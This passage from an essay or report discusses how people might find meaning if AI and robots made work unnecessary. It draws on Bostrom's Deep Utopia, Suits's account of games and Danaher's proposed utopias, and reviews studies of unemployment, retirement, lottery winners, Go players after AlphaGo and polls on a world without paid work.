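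Bostrom tests this on one activity at a time, asking what would remain of it if a machine could supply each of its benefits directly. The method resembles what he calls a "philosophical particle accelerator," in which extreme conditions break values into their parts (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*).

A woman who runs every morning may do it for her heart, her figure, her mood and the company of a friend. Bostrom's tiny robots could take care of her heart and figure, a harmless drug could lift her mood, and she could meet her friend for breakfast instead. Her only remaining reason to run would be that she likes it, and she may find that she doesn't like it very much.

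Learning holds out longer, because installing knowledge directly in a brain would be extraordinarily difficult. Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, records Bostrom's account of the steps:

1. Read how a person's synapses, the connections between brain cells, are configured. There may be trillions of them.
2. Interpret what they encode now.
3. Work out how to change them so that they also encode the new knowledge, without damaging what is there or altering her personality too much.
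4. Physically make all the changes.

Bostrom thinks that installing knowledge directly in people's brains would take a mature superintelligence. Until then, anyone who wants to understand a book has to read it, even if a machine could write a better one. Once installation is possible, a student who spends three years learning Greek could have had the same knowledge within hours. Bostrom suggests that people with very long lives might then ration their discoveries, because they would have little left to learn, and save some mysteries for special occasions.

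Parenting seems the least likely of the three to become pointless. Bostrom claims that parents might slightly harm their child by doing tasks such as teaching and comforting when a machine would do them better, but in Bi's interview he adds that continuing an existing relationship has a value of its own. If somebody secretly replaced a mother with a perfect robot copy, the child might never notice, but something would still have gone wrong. Chace notes in his review that parenting still might not be enough to give a very long life its purpose. Raising two children, one after the other, for twenty years each would fill 4% of a thousand-year life.

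### Bostrom's five layers

Bostrom describes a good life as built up in layers, which he calls rings of defence. Each is meant to supply something the previous ones lack.

| Layer, in the book's terms | What it adds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonic valence | Pleasure | Lasting joy with no hangover |
| Experience texture | Something worth attending to | Delight in a sonata or in a proof one understands |
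| Autotelic activity | Doing things for their own sake | Dancing, or walking in a wood |
| Artificial purpose | Goals that people adopt in order to pursue them | Getting round a golf course in few strokes |
| Sociocultural entanglement | Goals that come from other people and shared customs | Speaking at a friend's wedding |

He takes pleasure more seriously than most philosophers do, and told Clearer Thinking that it might turn out to be the most important layer. He suspects that people who look down on it would change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology might offer. Even if they did, that wouldn't show they were right to, since a drug can make people approve of taking it. Robert Nozick's objection, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is that many people would refuse to plug into a machine that gave them whatever experiences they liked, because they want to do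 things and not just have the experience of doing them.

Experience texture answers part of this objection, since somebody who admires a real proof is responding to something outside her own mind. But she might run out of things to admire. Bostrom distinguishes *boredom*, which is a feeling, from *boringness*, which is a fact about a life. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who has rewired his own mind to love carving chair legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Peer's life is very boring, although he never feels bored. Utopians could abolish boredom the same way and end up with similarly boring lives.

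Bostrom replies that although profound truths about human nature may run out, some pleasures don't wear out with repetition. He suggests that a cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. He also replies that a life that had stopped growing could keep changing like a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but never quite repeats a pattern. These replies are reasonable, within limits, since few people think a contented retired gardener wastes his life because his roses are much the same every year.

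Chace questions whether a "solved world" could exist at all, because solving one problem has always revealed new ones. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* makes a similar point about mathematics, where an answer can raise questions that nobody could have formulated before. It also expresses the hope that AI, while blunting the minds of lazy people, will inspire ambitious ones. New questions would keep life interesting, but they wouldn't make people useful again if machines answered them first.

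### Games and the charge of pretence

Adopting a goal just to have something to do can look like make-believe. Bostrom raised this worry himself on the Clearer Thinking podcast, noting that nobody needs a golf ball to go into eighteen holes.

Pretence requires acting as if something were true when it isn't, so the charge doesn't apply to the first three layers. Someone who enjoys the sun or dances in her kitchen isn't claiming to serve a purpose. The charge doesn't apply to golf either, because golfers know that the ball doesn't need to be moved. But a town whose machines put out every fire might set fire to empty houses so that volunteers could put them out. The volunteers would really be fighting fires, and they could take pride in their skill without pretending. They would be pretending if they took pride in protecting the town, because the machines already do that.

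Bernard Suits explained how a freely chosen goal can demand real skill. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a dialogue whose hero, the idle insect of Aesop's fable, would rather starve than give up playing. Its short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The longer definition has four parts, which a 400-metre race illustrates:

- *A goal that one can describe without mentioning the game.* Each runner wants to get past a certain point on the ground before the others.
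- *Permitted means.* She may run round the track.
- *Rules that forbid quicker means.* She may not cut across the grass or ride a motorcycle.
- *An attitude.* She accepts the rules because they make the race possible.

The attitude matters most in a world full of machines. As New Statesman (2019) points out in a discussion of Suits, a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride to the top. She wants to get there by climbing, and no machine can do that for her. The rules exclude the easy ways up, so the ascent is difficult, and she completes it by her own skill. That makes it an achievement by Bradford's definition, even though nobody needed anyone on the summit.

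Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common, and New Statesman concedes that Suits's analysis doesn't exactly fit the English word "game". The argument here needs only that many activities have the structure Suits describes. Difficulty alone doesn't make an achievement worth much, though. Memorising a telephone directory backwards would be very hard, but one might reasonably think it less worthwhile than learning the violin.

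Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, a mostly sympathetic discussion of *Deep Utopia*, raises a different problem. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from a lifter's genes and training plan exactly how much she would lift in two years, there would be little reason to watch. If people could also buy better bodies, the richest would win, and the contest would become a dispute over which bodies to allow. This would probably ruin some professional sports, but it would do less harm to amateurs, who already put up with a lot of predictability. In chess, a player rated 400 points above her opponent can expect to score about ten of every eleven points, yet people at very different levels still enjoy playing each other.

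Alexander is most enthusiastic about setting aside zones without the helpful machines, a proposal that Bostrom mentions only in passing. In such a zone, somebody who fell into a crevasse while climbing Everest really would die. Alexander asks what should happen if a dying climber calls for help and says she regrets her choice. People would have to agree in advance on whether a rescue was possible. He thinks such questions might make politics a lasting source of meaning.

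Whole communities might also limit themselves. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that radical abundance could make people worse off because human brains evolved under scarcity, and that communities should decide together how much is enough. A village that voted to farm without machines would really go hungry after a bad harvest. Its farming might still be a game by Suits's definition if the villagers had given up the machines to make farming matter.

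Suits argued that in a utopia where nobody needs to work, playing games would be the only thing left worth doing, and that it would be valuable enough to make life there worth living. But he doubted that this would satisfy people. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper predicts that most people would find a life of games unbearable once they realised they were living one. They would start telling themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by machines, and that long-solved scientific problems still need solving. The ending suggests that people could play games without deceiving themselves, but may be tempted not to because they want others to need what they do. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, complains that scholars of games usually quote Suits's short definition and neglect the book's puzzles about play and the good life.

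### Purposes that only one person can fulfil

Bostrom's last layer is meant to supply purposes that people don't simply invent for themselves. On Clearer Thinking, he explained it with two people, A and B. B wants A to do something herself. A cares about B and wants him to get what he wants, so she has a reason to do it. She can't hand the task to a machine, because then B wouldn't get what he wanted.

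Some promises can be kept only by the person who made them. Someone who promises that her neighbour's plants will get watered can send a robot, but if she promises to visit him in hospital, she has to go herself. Handmade gifts and wedding speeches are similar. If the best man reads out a brilliant speech written by a machine, the couple may feel that he hasn't done what they asked of him. In these cases the result includes the person who brings it about, so machines can't produce it alone, however good they are. The premise that human effort makes no difference where machines do everything better is therefore false here.

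Alexander finds part of this gimmicky. In his example, a woman pledges to be sad unless her friend climbs Everest, so that he can enjoy saving her from sadness and she can enjoy having given him a purpose. His suspicion is reasonable, because neither of them wants anything apart from the scheme. The friend climbs only to relieve her sadness, and she arranged to be sad only so that he would climb.

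The hospital visit is different because the neighbour wants company whether or not his visitor needs something to do. A daughter who wants her father at her wedding would want him there even if he already had plenty to do. These purposes pass the test of whether the other person would still want the thing if it gave nobody a purpose. Alexander's pledge fails this test, and so would a request that a friend made only to keep someone occupied.

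Traditions can also involve things that people must do themselves. A family that honours a dead grandmother's wish for her descendants to remember her can't delegate the remembering, and nobody can fast on another person's behalf. Alexander wonders how religion would fare if superintelligence settled which faith, if any, is true. Worship might then feel like a routine administrative duty. Even so, family customs and many communal rituals could continue without any mystery about the universe.

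Bostrom calls reasons like these *quiet values*. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but invisible until the sun goes down. The sun stands for urgent needs such as curing disease and preventing cruelty. When those needs are gone, he thinks people would notice quiet values, such as honouring ancestors or giving their relationships a beautiful shape, and should give them more weight. The comparison is attractive but doesn't prove much, since people who have free time don't reliably spend it honouring their ancestors.

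These purposes also depend on people continuing to care who does things. If a lonely patient came to prefer a machine's company, her neighbour would lose the purpose of keeping her company. Bostrom told Bi that there might still be demand for human priests, prostitutes and politicians, but these are only a few professions, and the demand could shrink if people's tastes changed.

### Danaher's two utopias

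Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia* that work is bad for most people most of the time, even when they enjoy it, and that society should hurry to abolish it. He defines work as anything people do for pay or in the hope of pay, which excludes most housework and childcare. His reasons, as Pitts reports them in a review also titled *Automation and Utopia*, include insecure jobs, employers' power over workers and unfair pay. Danaher thinks it would be harder to fix these problems than to make jobs unnecessary and pay everyone a basic income. Pitts replies that Danaher gives up too quickly on workers organising to improve their conditions.

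Danaher is much less optimistic about automation outside the workplace, where he sees five threats to a good life. Machines separate people from their achievements. They make the world so hard to understand that people treat the machines superstitiously. They monopolise attention. They manipulate and dominate people. Finally, they turn people into *moral patients*, who have good things happen to them but no longer bring about much themselves.

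His first possible remedy is the *Cyborg Utopia*, in which people merge with machines to stay capable. Humans became successful by solving problems that other animals couldn't, and cyborgs might keep that advantage. Danaher defends this idea at length, but gives several reasons for preferring something else. Cyborgs who stay useful would probably stay employed, with everything he dislikes about employment. They would depend on their implants and on whoever supplies them. Merging with machines could upset values that rest on what humans are like. And the technology is unlikely to improve many lives soon, since existing implants mostly restore lost abilities.

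The definition of human contribution exposes a further difficulty with the Cyborg Utopia. Suppose that a surgeon with an AI implant operates as well as the best machine. To find out what she adds, we would have to compare her with the implant's software running a robot arm without her. If the two did equally well, merging would have made her more capable without making her needed, even if she felt that she was in control. Merging solves the problem only if the biological part keeps adding something.

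Danaher prefers the *Virtual Utopia*, in which people devote themselves to games and other projects they choose. He calls an activity virtual to the extent that its stakes are low compared with survival or a struggle for power, so a chess club could belong to this utopia as well as a game played in a headset. He thinks most activities are partly virtual and partly real. People in the Virtual Utopia can form real friendships, develop real skills and wrong each other, so ordinary morality still applies.

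He prefers it for three main reasons. The first is agency, because people who set themselves goals and master difficult skills are no longer moral patients. The second is pluralism. People disagree about the best way to live, so any single utopia would have to force some of them into it, whereas a society of many virtual worlds can offer each of them a different one. The third is that he expects such a society to be stable, presumably because people who dislike one world can leave it for another instead of fighting over it.

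Danaher admits that retreating to virtual worlds looks at first like giving up. Nozick's experience machine is a poor comparison, because its user only seems to write a great novel, while someone who wins a chess tournament online has really won it. This argument works for skill and friendship but less well for power, because people could be superb players and still have no say in who runs the computers. Of Danaher's five threats, games address the loss of achievement and some of the passivity, but they don't stop anybody from manipulating or dominating the players, so a Virtual Utopia could also be a preserve for people.

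Pitts similarly objects that Danaher doesn't explain what would keep the owners of the simulations from exploiting the people inside, or whether everyone would have equal access. He also asks what would happen to the climate and the natural world if people gave them less attention. A Virtual Utopia therefore needs something like the commune's assemblies outside it, and some players would have to leave their games to attend.

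### When nobody needs you

People often long to be needed less, though the discussion so far has treated being needed as a good thing. A man who gets up three times a night for a father with dementia knows he is needed. So does a mother who can't leave a job she hates because her wages feed the family. The people of the repair town are needed every day of their lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* observes that leisure doesn't guarantee a meaningful life, "but neither does economic necessity".

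Wanting to be needed can be a slightly dubious wish, since it requires other people to have needs. A doctor who regretted a cure for cancer because it would end her usefulness would have her priorities wrong. But a doctor could be delighted for her patients and still miss the work, just as parents can be proud when their children leave home and still miss them.

Much of what people value most never depended on usefulness. Aristotle thought contemplation was the best activity, partly because people love it only for its own sake. Children play before they can do anything useful. Someone who values a person only for her help is not much of a friend to her. Love is more complicated, because people usually want to do things for those they love, and a father might feel shut out if robots could always help his child better than he could. The personal purposes described above would leave him some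 things to do, but fewer than fathers have now.

How sad a life without necessary effort seems may depend on where one grew up. Bostrom briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and Peter McCluskey, in a review of Bostrom's book, thinks this is a stronger argument than the book's main ones. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic more than two thousand years old, a carpenter dismisses an enormous tree because its wood is good for nothing. The tree appears to him in a dream and says that it would have been cut down long ago if its wood had been useful. McCluskey thinks Bostrom is mostly answering people like himself, academics in rich Western countries, whose values are fairly recent and could change again.

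Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* goes further and asks why Bostrom imagines people in a perfectly adjustable world keeping the desires of their ancestors on the savannah. It argues that they would want to change, and that the beings they became might not care about purpose. This may well be true, but it can't reassure someone who cares about purpose now. Taylor's gods could likewise make Sisyphus want to roll his stone, and Wolf would still say that he was wasting his time.

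Agatonović's claim that meaning is intrinsically tied to work is harder to assess, because "work" has more than one sense. If it means a job, there are plenty of counterexamples, including many monks and amateur naturalists who have led meaningful lives without one. Agatonović describes work as a traditional means of self-realisation, an idea he draws partly from Karl Marx. Marx's example of really free work was composing music, which he said took the most intense exertion. Work in that sense requires effort and seriousness, but nobody has to depend on the result, so a composer could keep doing it even if machines composed better music. Banks's composer kept composing in that situation, though he wasn't quite content with it.

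The hardest part is deciding how much the losses matter. Hammerton's main criticism of *Deep Utopia* is that Bostrom suggests pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh them against it. *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a reader with a related complaint, that the book surveys possible answers instead of making specific predictions. Philosophers have no agreed scale for such comparisons, but some are easy. Hardly anyone would bring back smallpox to give doctors meaningful work, so the meaning they found in fighting it can't have been worth the deaths.

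That comparison is easy because the alternative is so terrible. Holding the machines back would do far less harm in other cases. If the commune told its machines to leave a few theorems unproved, nobody would die, and a woman who proved one after ten years would be the first to know it was true. Like a climber who refuses the helicopter, she would owe her chance to a rule her neighbours had made. But she would still have discovered something that neither the machines nor the rest of the commune knew.

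## Studies of people who do not need to work

No society runs without human work, but many people live without a job, and researchers have been asking them for decades how they are doing. Chan and colleagues bring together studies of unemployed people, lottery winners, retirees, citizens of the Gulf states and people who live on a spouse's income. Unlike the other groups, unemployed people do need work, but they show what happens when a job ends against someone's will.

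Chan and colleagues conclude that people can live well without a job, and usually do if they chose to give it up. They selected the studies by judgement, without a fixed procedure, and they work for Google DeepMind, which develops AI. The studies themselves are mostly by university economists and psychologists who weren't thinking about AI.

### Mood, satisfaction and purpose

Researchers measure wellbeing in several ways, and the results don't always agree. They measure *daily mood* by asking people how they felt during particular hours of the day. They measure *life satisfaction* by asking them to judge their lives as a whole, often on a scale from 0 to 10. They measure *sense of purpose* by asking whether they feel that their lives have a direction or a meaning. A mother with a newborn might report a low mood this week but a strong sense of purpose.

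Money affects life satisfaction and sense of purpose differently. Stevenson shows in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, both within countries and between them, so going from $5,000 a year to $10,000 adds about as much satisfaction as going from $50,000 to $100,000. But in a Gallup poll of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared once they accounted for religion, which is stronger in poor countries.

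The Japanese government began asking people about *ikigai* (what makes life worth living) in 2024. Richer people report a little more of it, but volunteering and taking part in the community matter much more. If machines made everybody rich, people would probably become more satisfied with their lives, other things being equal, but these figures give little reason to expect them to feel more purpose.

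### Losing a job

Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but unemployment may not be the cause. Unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, and *Job displacement and subjective well-being* points out that people who have come to dislike their work may quit. Researchers therefore study people whose whole company closed. Everyone loses their job in a closure, however happy they were, so if these workers become less satisfied than similar people elsewhere, the closure is the likely cause. These studies confirm that losing a job lowers life satisfaction.

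In 2009, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined more than 300 studies of unemployment and mental health. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems such as depression or anxiety, compared with 16% of employed people. Studies that followed people over time or looked at workplace closures indicated that unemployment caused at least part of the difference.

Job loss also affects people's health. According to Chan and colleagues, Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen found that Danish workers whose plants had closed had a 79% higher risk of dying in the year they lost their jobs, and still an 11% higher risk 20 years later. Few people of working age die in any one year, so the extra deaths were a small share of the workers. Denmark has a generous welfare system, so poverty probably doesn't explain them all. Poverty does make the harm worse, though. In another study, plant closures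 increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, and savings protected the Americans but made no difference to the Europeans.

The daily moods of unemployed people are better than one would guess from their life satisfaction. Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. The unemployed enjoyed the same activities less than the employed did, but they spent more of the day on pleasant ones, because many people don't much enjoy work. The table uses invented mood scores out of 10 to show how these two effects can cancel out.

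| | Employed person | Unemployed person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 8 hours at 4 | None |
| Free time | 8 hours at 7 | 16 hours at 5.5 |
| Average mood | 5.5 | 5.5 |

People without jobs may also keep much of their sense of purpose. *Using Solution-Focused Coaching in Social Work Practice with the Long-Term Unemployed* cites research in which unemployment harmed people's mood and sense of purpose much less than their judgement of their own situation. So the low life satisfaction of unemployed people is weak evidence that life without a job feels meaningless.

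The best-known study of unemployment had bleaker findings. In the winter of 1931 to 1932, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their helpers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Most of its families were living on unemployment relief. The men had all day to read, but the villagers borrowed only about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. The researchers timed people walking down the main street and found that men walked more slowly than women and kept stopping. When asked to write down what they had done that day, many men could hardly account for the hours between getting up and lunch. The women still had to cook, clean and mend clothes, and complained of having too little time.

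*Marienthal* shows that free time doesn't automatically lead to reading and conversation, but it can't separate the effects of having no work from the effects of poverty. The families with the least money were generally the most apathetic.

In 1981, Jahoda argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with others, status, regular activity and a purpose they share with other people. The psychologist David Fryer replied that unemployed people suffer mainly because they are poor and can't plan their lives. An Australian study tested both explanations on unemployed people. Financial strain predicted their wellbeing best, but status, structure and shared purpose also mattered.

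European surveys suggest that unemployed people often see their friends as much as employed people do, or more. They do drop out of clubs and expensive outings, but largely because they can't afford them. So in a society that gave everybody enough money, people without jobs might not be lonely, but they could still lack status, a reason to get up and something to work on together.

### Retiring from unemployment

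Losing a job usually changes a person's income, daily routine and standing at once, so it is hard to tell which change hurts. Long-term unemployed people who reach retirement age are useful to study because their standing changes, since nobody expects a pensioner to look for a job, while their income and routine stay about the same.

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) followed people in a German household survey from 1984 to 2009. Those who retired from a job stayed about as satisfied as before, while the long-term unemployed became substantially more satisfied when they retired. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) puts the increase at about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice the gain from getting married. According to VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, this returned them to their level of satisfaction before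 they last became unemployed.

Hetschko and colleagues found an even larger increase among people who had no say in when they retired. This makes it unlikely that the increase occurred because people who were already feeling better chose to retire. The increase was also larger for men than for women.

In the version published in 2014, Hetschko and colleagues attribute the increase to a social norm. People expect able-bodied adults of working age to have a job, so an unemployed man falls short of his own and others' expectations. Once he retires, he is doing what people his age are supposed to do. The larger effect for men fits this explanation, since the expectation has traditionally been stronger for them.

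Retirement also ends job applications, rejections and appointments at the employment office. In a summary of the study quoted by Marginal Revolution, the journalist Catherine Rampell remarks that hope keeps unemployed people unhappy. The study therefore isolates the harm of being unemployed from the harm of having little money or nothing to do, and shame may be only part of it. A later study covering several European countries found that depression among people without jobs fell by 23% when they passed the age for early retirement, though their government payments did not rise significantly and they didn't become more sociable.

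If the norm of having a job causes much of the harm, unemployment should hurt less where many people are unemployed. A British study cited by Chan and colleagues found that unemployed people suffered less if their partner, the other adults in their home or many people of their sex in the region were also out of work. In the commune, nobody would have to explain why they don't have a job, because nobody has one.

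After the Danish plant closures, however, deaths rose more where local unemployment was high. In 2020, when the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work through no fault of their own, people without work were still much less happy than those who had kept their jobs. *COVID-19 employment shocks and safety net expansion* puts the gap at about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. Being unemployed alongside many others can apparently remove some of the shame without removing the worry about money and the future.

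### Winning the lottery

Most lottery winners keep working, even though they can often afford to stop. Chan and colleagues report that, across several American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of winners kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in one Swedish study and $7.2 million in one American study, both in 2026 dollars.

Some of the Swedish prizes were too small to test whether people would work if they didn't need to. At a return of 4%, $400,000 brings in $16,000 a year, which few people could live on. The American study is a better test because the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to how they saw themselves or if they already had rewarding jobs. The study was small, though, with just over a hundred winners.

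Many of the Swedish lottery winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Another Swedish study estimated that, over their lifetimes, winners give up earnings worth about 11% of the prize to have more free time.

Musk's prediction that work will be optional may be less welcome than it sounds for people who would behave like these winners. A nurse who returns to her ward after winning a fortune still has patients who depend on her and colleagues who would be short-handed without her. If robots could do her job just as well, going back would be more like pursuing a hobby, and the lottery studies don't show whether she would still want to.

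### Retirement

Retirees are the largest group of people who don't work and don't want to. In large American surveys, more than 90% of them say they are satisfied with their lives, although most have less money than before and many have worse health. When Mo Wang followed Americans through retirement, about 70% felt about the same, about 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5% became steadily happier, often after leaving stressful jobs. He found no group that got worse and stayed worse. But his data covered only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, which may have left out some who fared badly.

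Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that they were forced to stop working, because of illness, a layoff or a relative who needed care. They do much worse than people who retired by choice, and in some ways resemble the unemployed. The gap remains when researchers allow for differences in health, income and the kind of job people had, so it is probably not due only to illness, which forces people out of work and makes them miserable.

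Averaged over many studies, retirees have a slightly weaker sense of purpose than people who still work, but the difference varies greatly between jobs. To estimate the effect of retirement, Ayse Yemiscigil and colleagues used the ages at which Americans become eligible for a state pension, because many people retire at those ages whether or not they feel that their lives have a purpose. Retirement often increased the sense of purpose of people who were poorer or less educated, or whose jobs were physically hard or gave them little control. It may give them time for a purpose outside work, though someone whose main purpose is her job, such as a professor, may lose it when she retires.

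Retirement may be bad for the mind. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared how well people in their early sixties in America, England and other European countries could remember a list of words. People did worse in countries whose pension rules encouraged them to retire early. Other differences between the countries, such as schooling, might explain this, but studies within America and Britain also found a decline after retirement. In a long-running study of British civil servants, verbal memory deteriorated 38% faster after retirement than before it, allowing for age, but reasoning and fluency did not deteriorate faster. Chan and colleagues think this supports the idea that people lose mental abilities they don't use, as the operators in Bainbridge's automated plants lost their manual skills.

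Retirees can get some of what a job gave them from volunteering or looking after grandchildren. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier and more satisfied, with a stronger sense of purpose. Some studies find these differences at one hour of volunteering a week, with little further gain beyond two. Healthy people are more likely to volunteer, however, so volunteering may not explain all of the difference. The gains are larger when volunteers feel appreciated. Grandparents who occasionally look after their grandchildren also tend to have better mental health, but raising them full-time is often a strain.

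### Living on a state or a spouse

The Gulf states used to guarantee most of their citizens something like a job for life. In 2001, the public sector employed more than 60% of working citizens in most of these countries, and 90% in the United Arab Emirates. The jobs were secure, well paid and often undemanding. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees do. Many young people in the Gulf preferred to stay unemployed until a government job came up.

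This is good evidence that people can be content in a job that the market wouldn't have created, but the wages were so generous that we can learn little from it about the work itself. It also compares two kinds of employee, so it can't show that these people were happier than they would have been with the same money and no job.

The Civilian Conservation Corps, an American scheme from the 1930s, is a better test of the work. It employed young men to plant trees, build trails and fight soil erosion. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%, though it made no difference to their wages at first. But the country badly needed that work, and a government that paid people to do what robots did better might not get the same result.

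State jobs also made Gulf citizens dependent on the state. After the price of oil fell in 2014, governments came under pressure and tried to move citizens into private jobs, but many had come to expect higher wages than private employers would pay. Some governments cut subsidies on necessities and often repressed people who objected. The section on agency makes a comparison with oil states because their citizens can do so little about decisions like these.

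In a study of American mothers, how well a mother fared depended most on whether her situation matched her wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than mothers who wanted to stay at home but had to work for the money. So the harm comes from being stuck at home rather than from staying there.

Living on a spouse's income is dangerous if the marriage goes wrong. Having a job makes a woman more likely to leave an unhappy marriage but no more likely to leave a happy one, which suggests that some women without jobs stay because they can't afford to leave. When couples over 50 divorce, the woman's standard of living falls by 45% on average and the man's by 21%, partly because many of these women gave up years of work to raise children. The wife may have been content until the marriage went wrong, so an earlier survey of life satisfaction might not have revealed the danger.

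### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess has remained popular even though machines have played it better than people since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess site, registered its 100 millionth member in December 2022, after lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* had brought in huge numbers of beginners, though many of those accounts are surely idle. Players can use a free program to find the best move in seconds, but the site bans anyone it catches doing so during an ordinary game.

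Most of these people were never going to be the best in the world, so it didn't matter much to them whether the best was a person or a machine. Go is a harder test, because some of its top players had devoted their lives to being the best.

The South Korean Go player Lee Sedol lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024, he told *The New York Times* that he could no longer enjoy the game. He has kept giving AI as his reason for retiring, though it may not have been the only one, since he was also in a dispute with the Korean Go association over membership fees at the time.

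Other professionals kept playing and got better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared, and they tried more moves that nobody had played before.

Lee's disappointment fits the previous section's argument that some achievements depend on being first or best. He lost what he valued in the game when he could no longer be the best, while his younger rivals apparently still valued beating one another. But professional Go players are a select group. They have audiences, prize money and human opponents who need someone to play against, and the statistics exclude those who quit because of AI.

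### What the public expects

Blue Rose Research, a polling company that works for Democrats, asked 12,000 Americans about a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. Of the respondents, 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, which published the results in December 2025, contrasts this answer with the view that such a world would be good because people could pursue their interests. Support for that view was highest among young people and non-voters, but was below 30% even in those groups.

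The respondents were judging what people in general need, which may differ from what they would miss themselves. A woman who can't wait to retire might agree with the 67% because she worries about what her neighbour's teenage sons would do all day. People often seem to think that automation will mainly affect others. In Rasmussen Reports' *Just 23% Think Artificial Intelligence Could Do Their Job*, 64% of American adults thought it likely that AI would be doing most jobs in 25 years, but only 23% thought it could do theirs.

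Americans also want help to come as jobs. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 54% wanted the government to respond to job losses from AI chiefly by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17% by giving people money. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismisses that report as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, because the report ends by showing which messages about AI win the most support for Democrats. ITIF is a think tank partly funded by technology companies, but its objection is fair, and some of the survey questions do seem to invite a particular answer.

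A survey with a different purpose found a weaker preference in the same direction. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to choose between a society with guaranteed jobs, shorter hours and better conditions, and one with a guaranteed income where work is no longer central. More people chose the society with guaranteed jobs (52%) than the one with a guaranteed income (39%). The sample was young, urban and online, so it doesn't represent the world's population.

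People's reasons varied more than their choices. Many of those who wanted jobs mentioned purpose and companionship, and others feared that idle people would turn to drink, drugs or crime. Among participants from Western Asia, 74% agreed that a guaranteed income could lead to dullness, violence and a loss of meaning, compared with only 10% of Buddhist participants. This gives some support to McCluskey's suspicion that the worry about purpose is partly cultural.

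About two thirds of the people in that survey said that their work made a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 27% called their job a good one by their own standards. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks from their own occupations and found that the more pointless a task felt, the more workers wanted AI to take it over. They measured pointlessness partly with the statement "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change", which is very close to the definition of being optional.

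This finding gives some reason to doubt that people will happily keep doing jobs that machines could do without them. But the study covered only tasks done mainly at a computer, and the ones that felt most pointless tended to be routine, such as processing loan applications. Someone who finds paperwork pointless may feel differently about cooking or teaching.

For Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, nearly 1,000 American voters wrote in their own words in April 2026 about how people should earn a living and find a purpose if AI does more and more of the work. Many mentioned caring for others and many recommended a skilled trade, answers that assume some work will still need a person. Some wondered whether people should still have to earn their income at all.

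Opinions about AI are changing quickly. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that excitement about AI has fallen in every age group since 2021. Politicians can use polls like these to learn what voters want during a transition, but the polls are poor evidence of how people would feel decades later in a life none of them has tried. Asking workers how they would feel about retirement has the same problem on a smaller scale, and most people who have retired say they are satisfied.

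### Which findings would carry over

All these people live in societies where most adults still have to work, which Chan and colleagues call the most serious limitation of their review. It matters more for some findings than for others.

The dangers of dependence would probably remain if robots did the necessary work, and might get worse. A wife without an income can look for a job, and a Gulf citizen can in principle move to a private company. People whose labour nobody wanted would have neither option, so they would need some other power over whoever supplied them, such as votes or shares in the machines.

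Choice would probably still matter too, since it made a difference to both retirees and mothers, whose circumstances were quite different. But this evidence applies most directly to the years when jobs are disappearing. A government could let a 58-year-old driver decide when to stop working, and the evidence suggests that he would be better off for it. His granddaughter might never have a job to give up, in which case she could choose how to spend her time but not whether she was needed.

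The shame of being unemployed may not carry over to a future in which nobody has a job, because it comes from breaking a norm that other people keep, and that norm would presumably weaken. While some people still had jobs, those who had lost theirs to machines would suffer much as unemployed people do now. Chan and colleagues therefore expect uneven automation to be worse for people's mental health than automation that reaches everybody's job. An income from the state could pay the bills in either case. The researchers think it wouldn't restore the standing of people without jobs where the norm was still strong, but might come closer to being enough where the norm had weakened.

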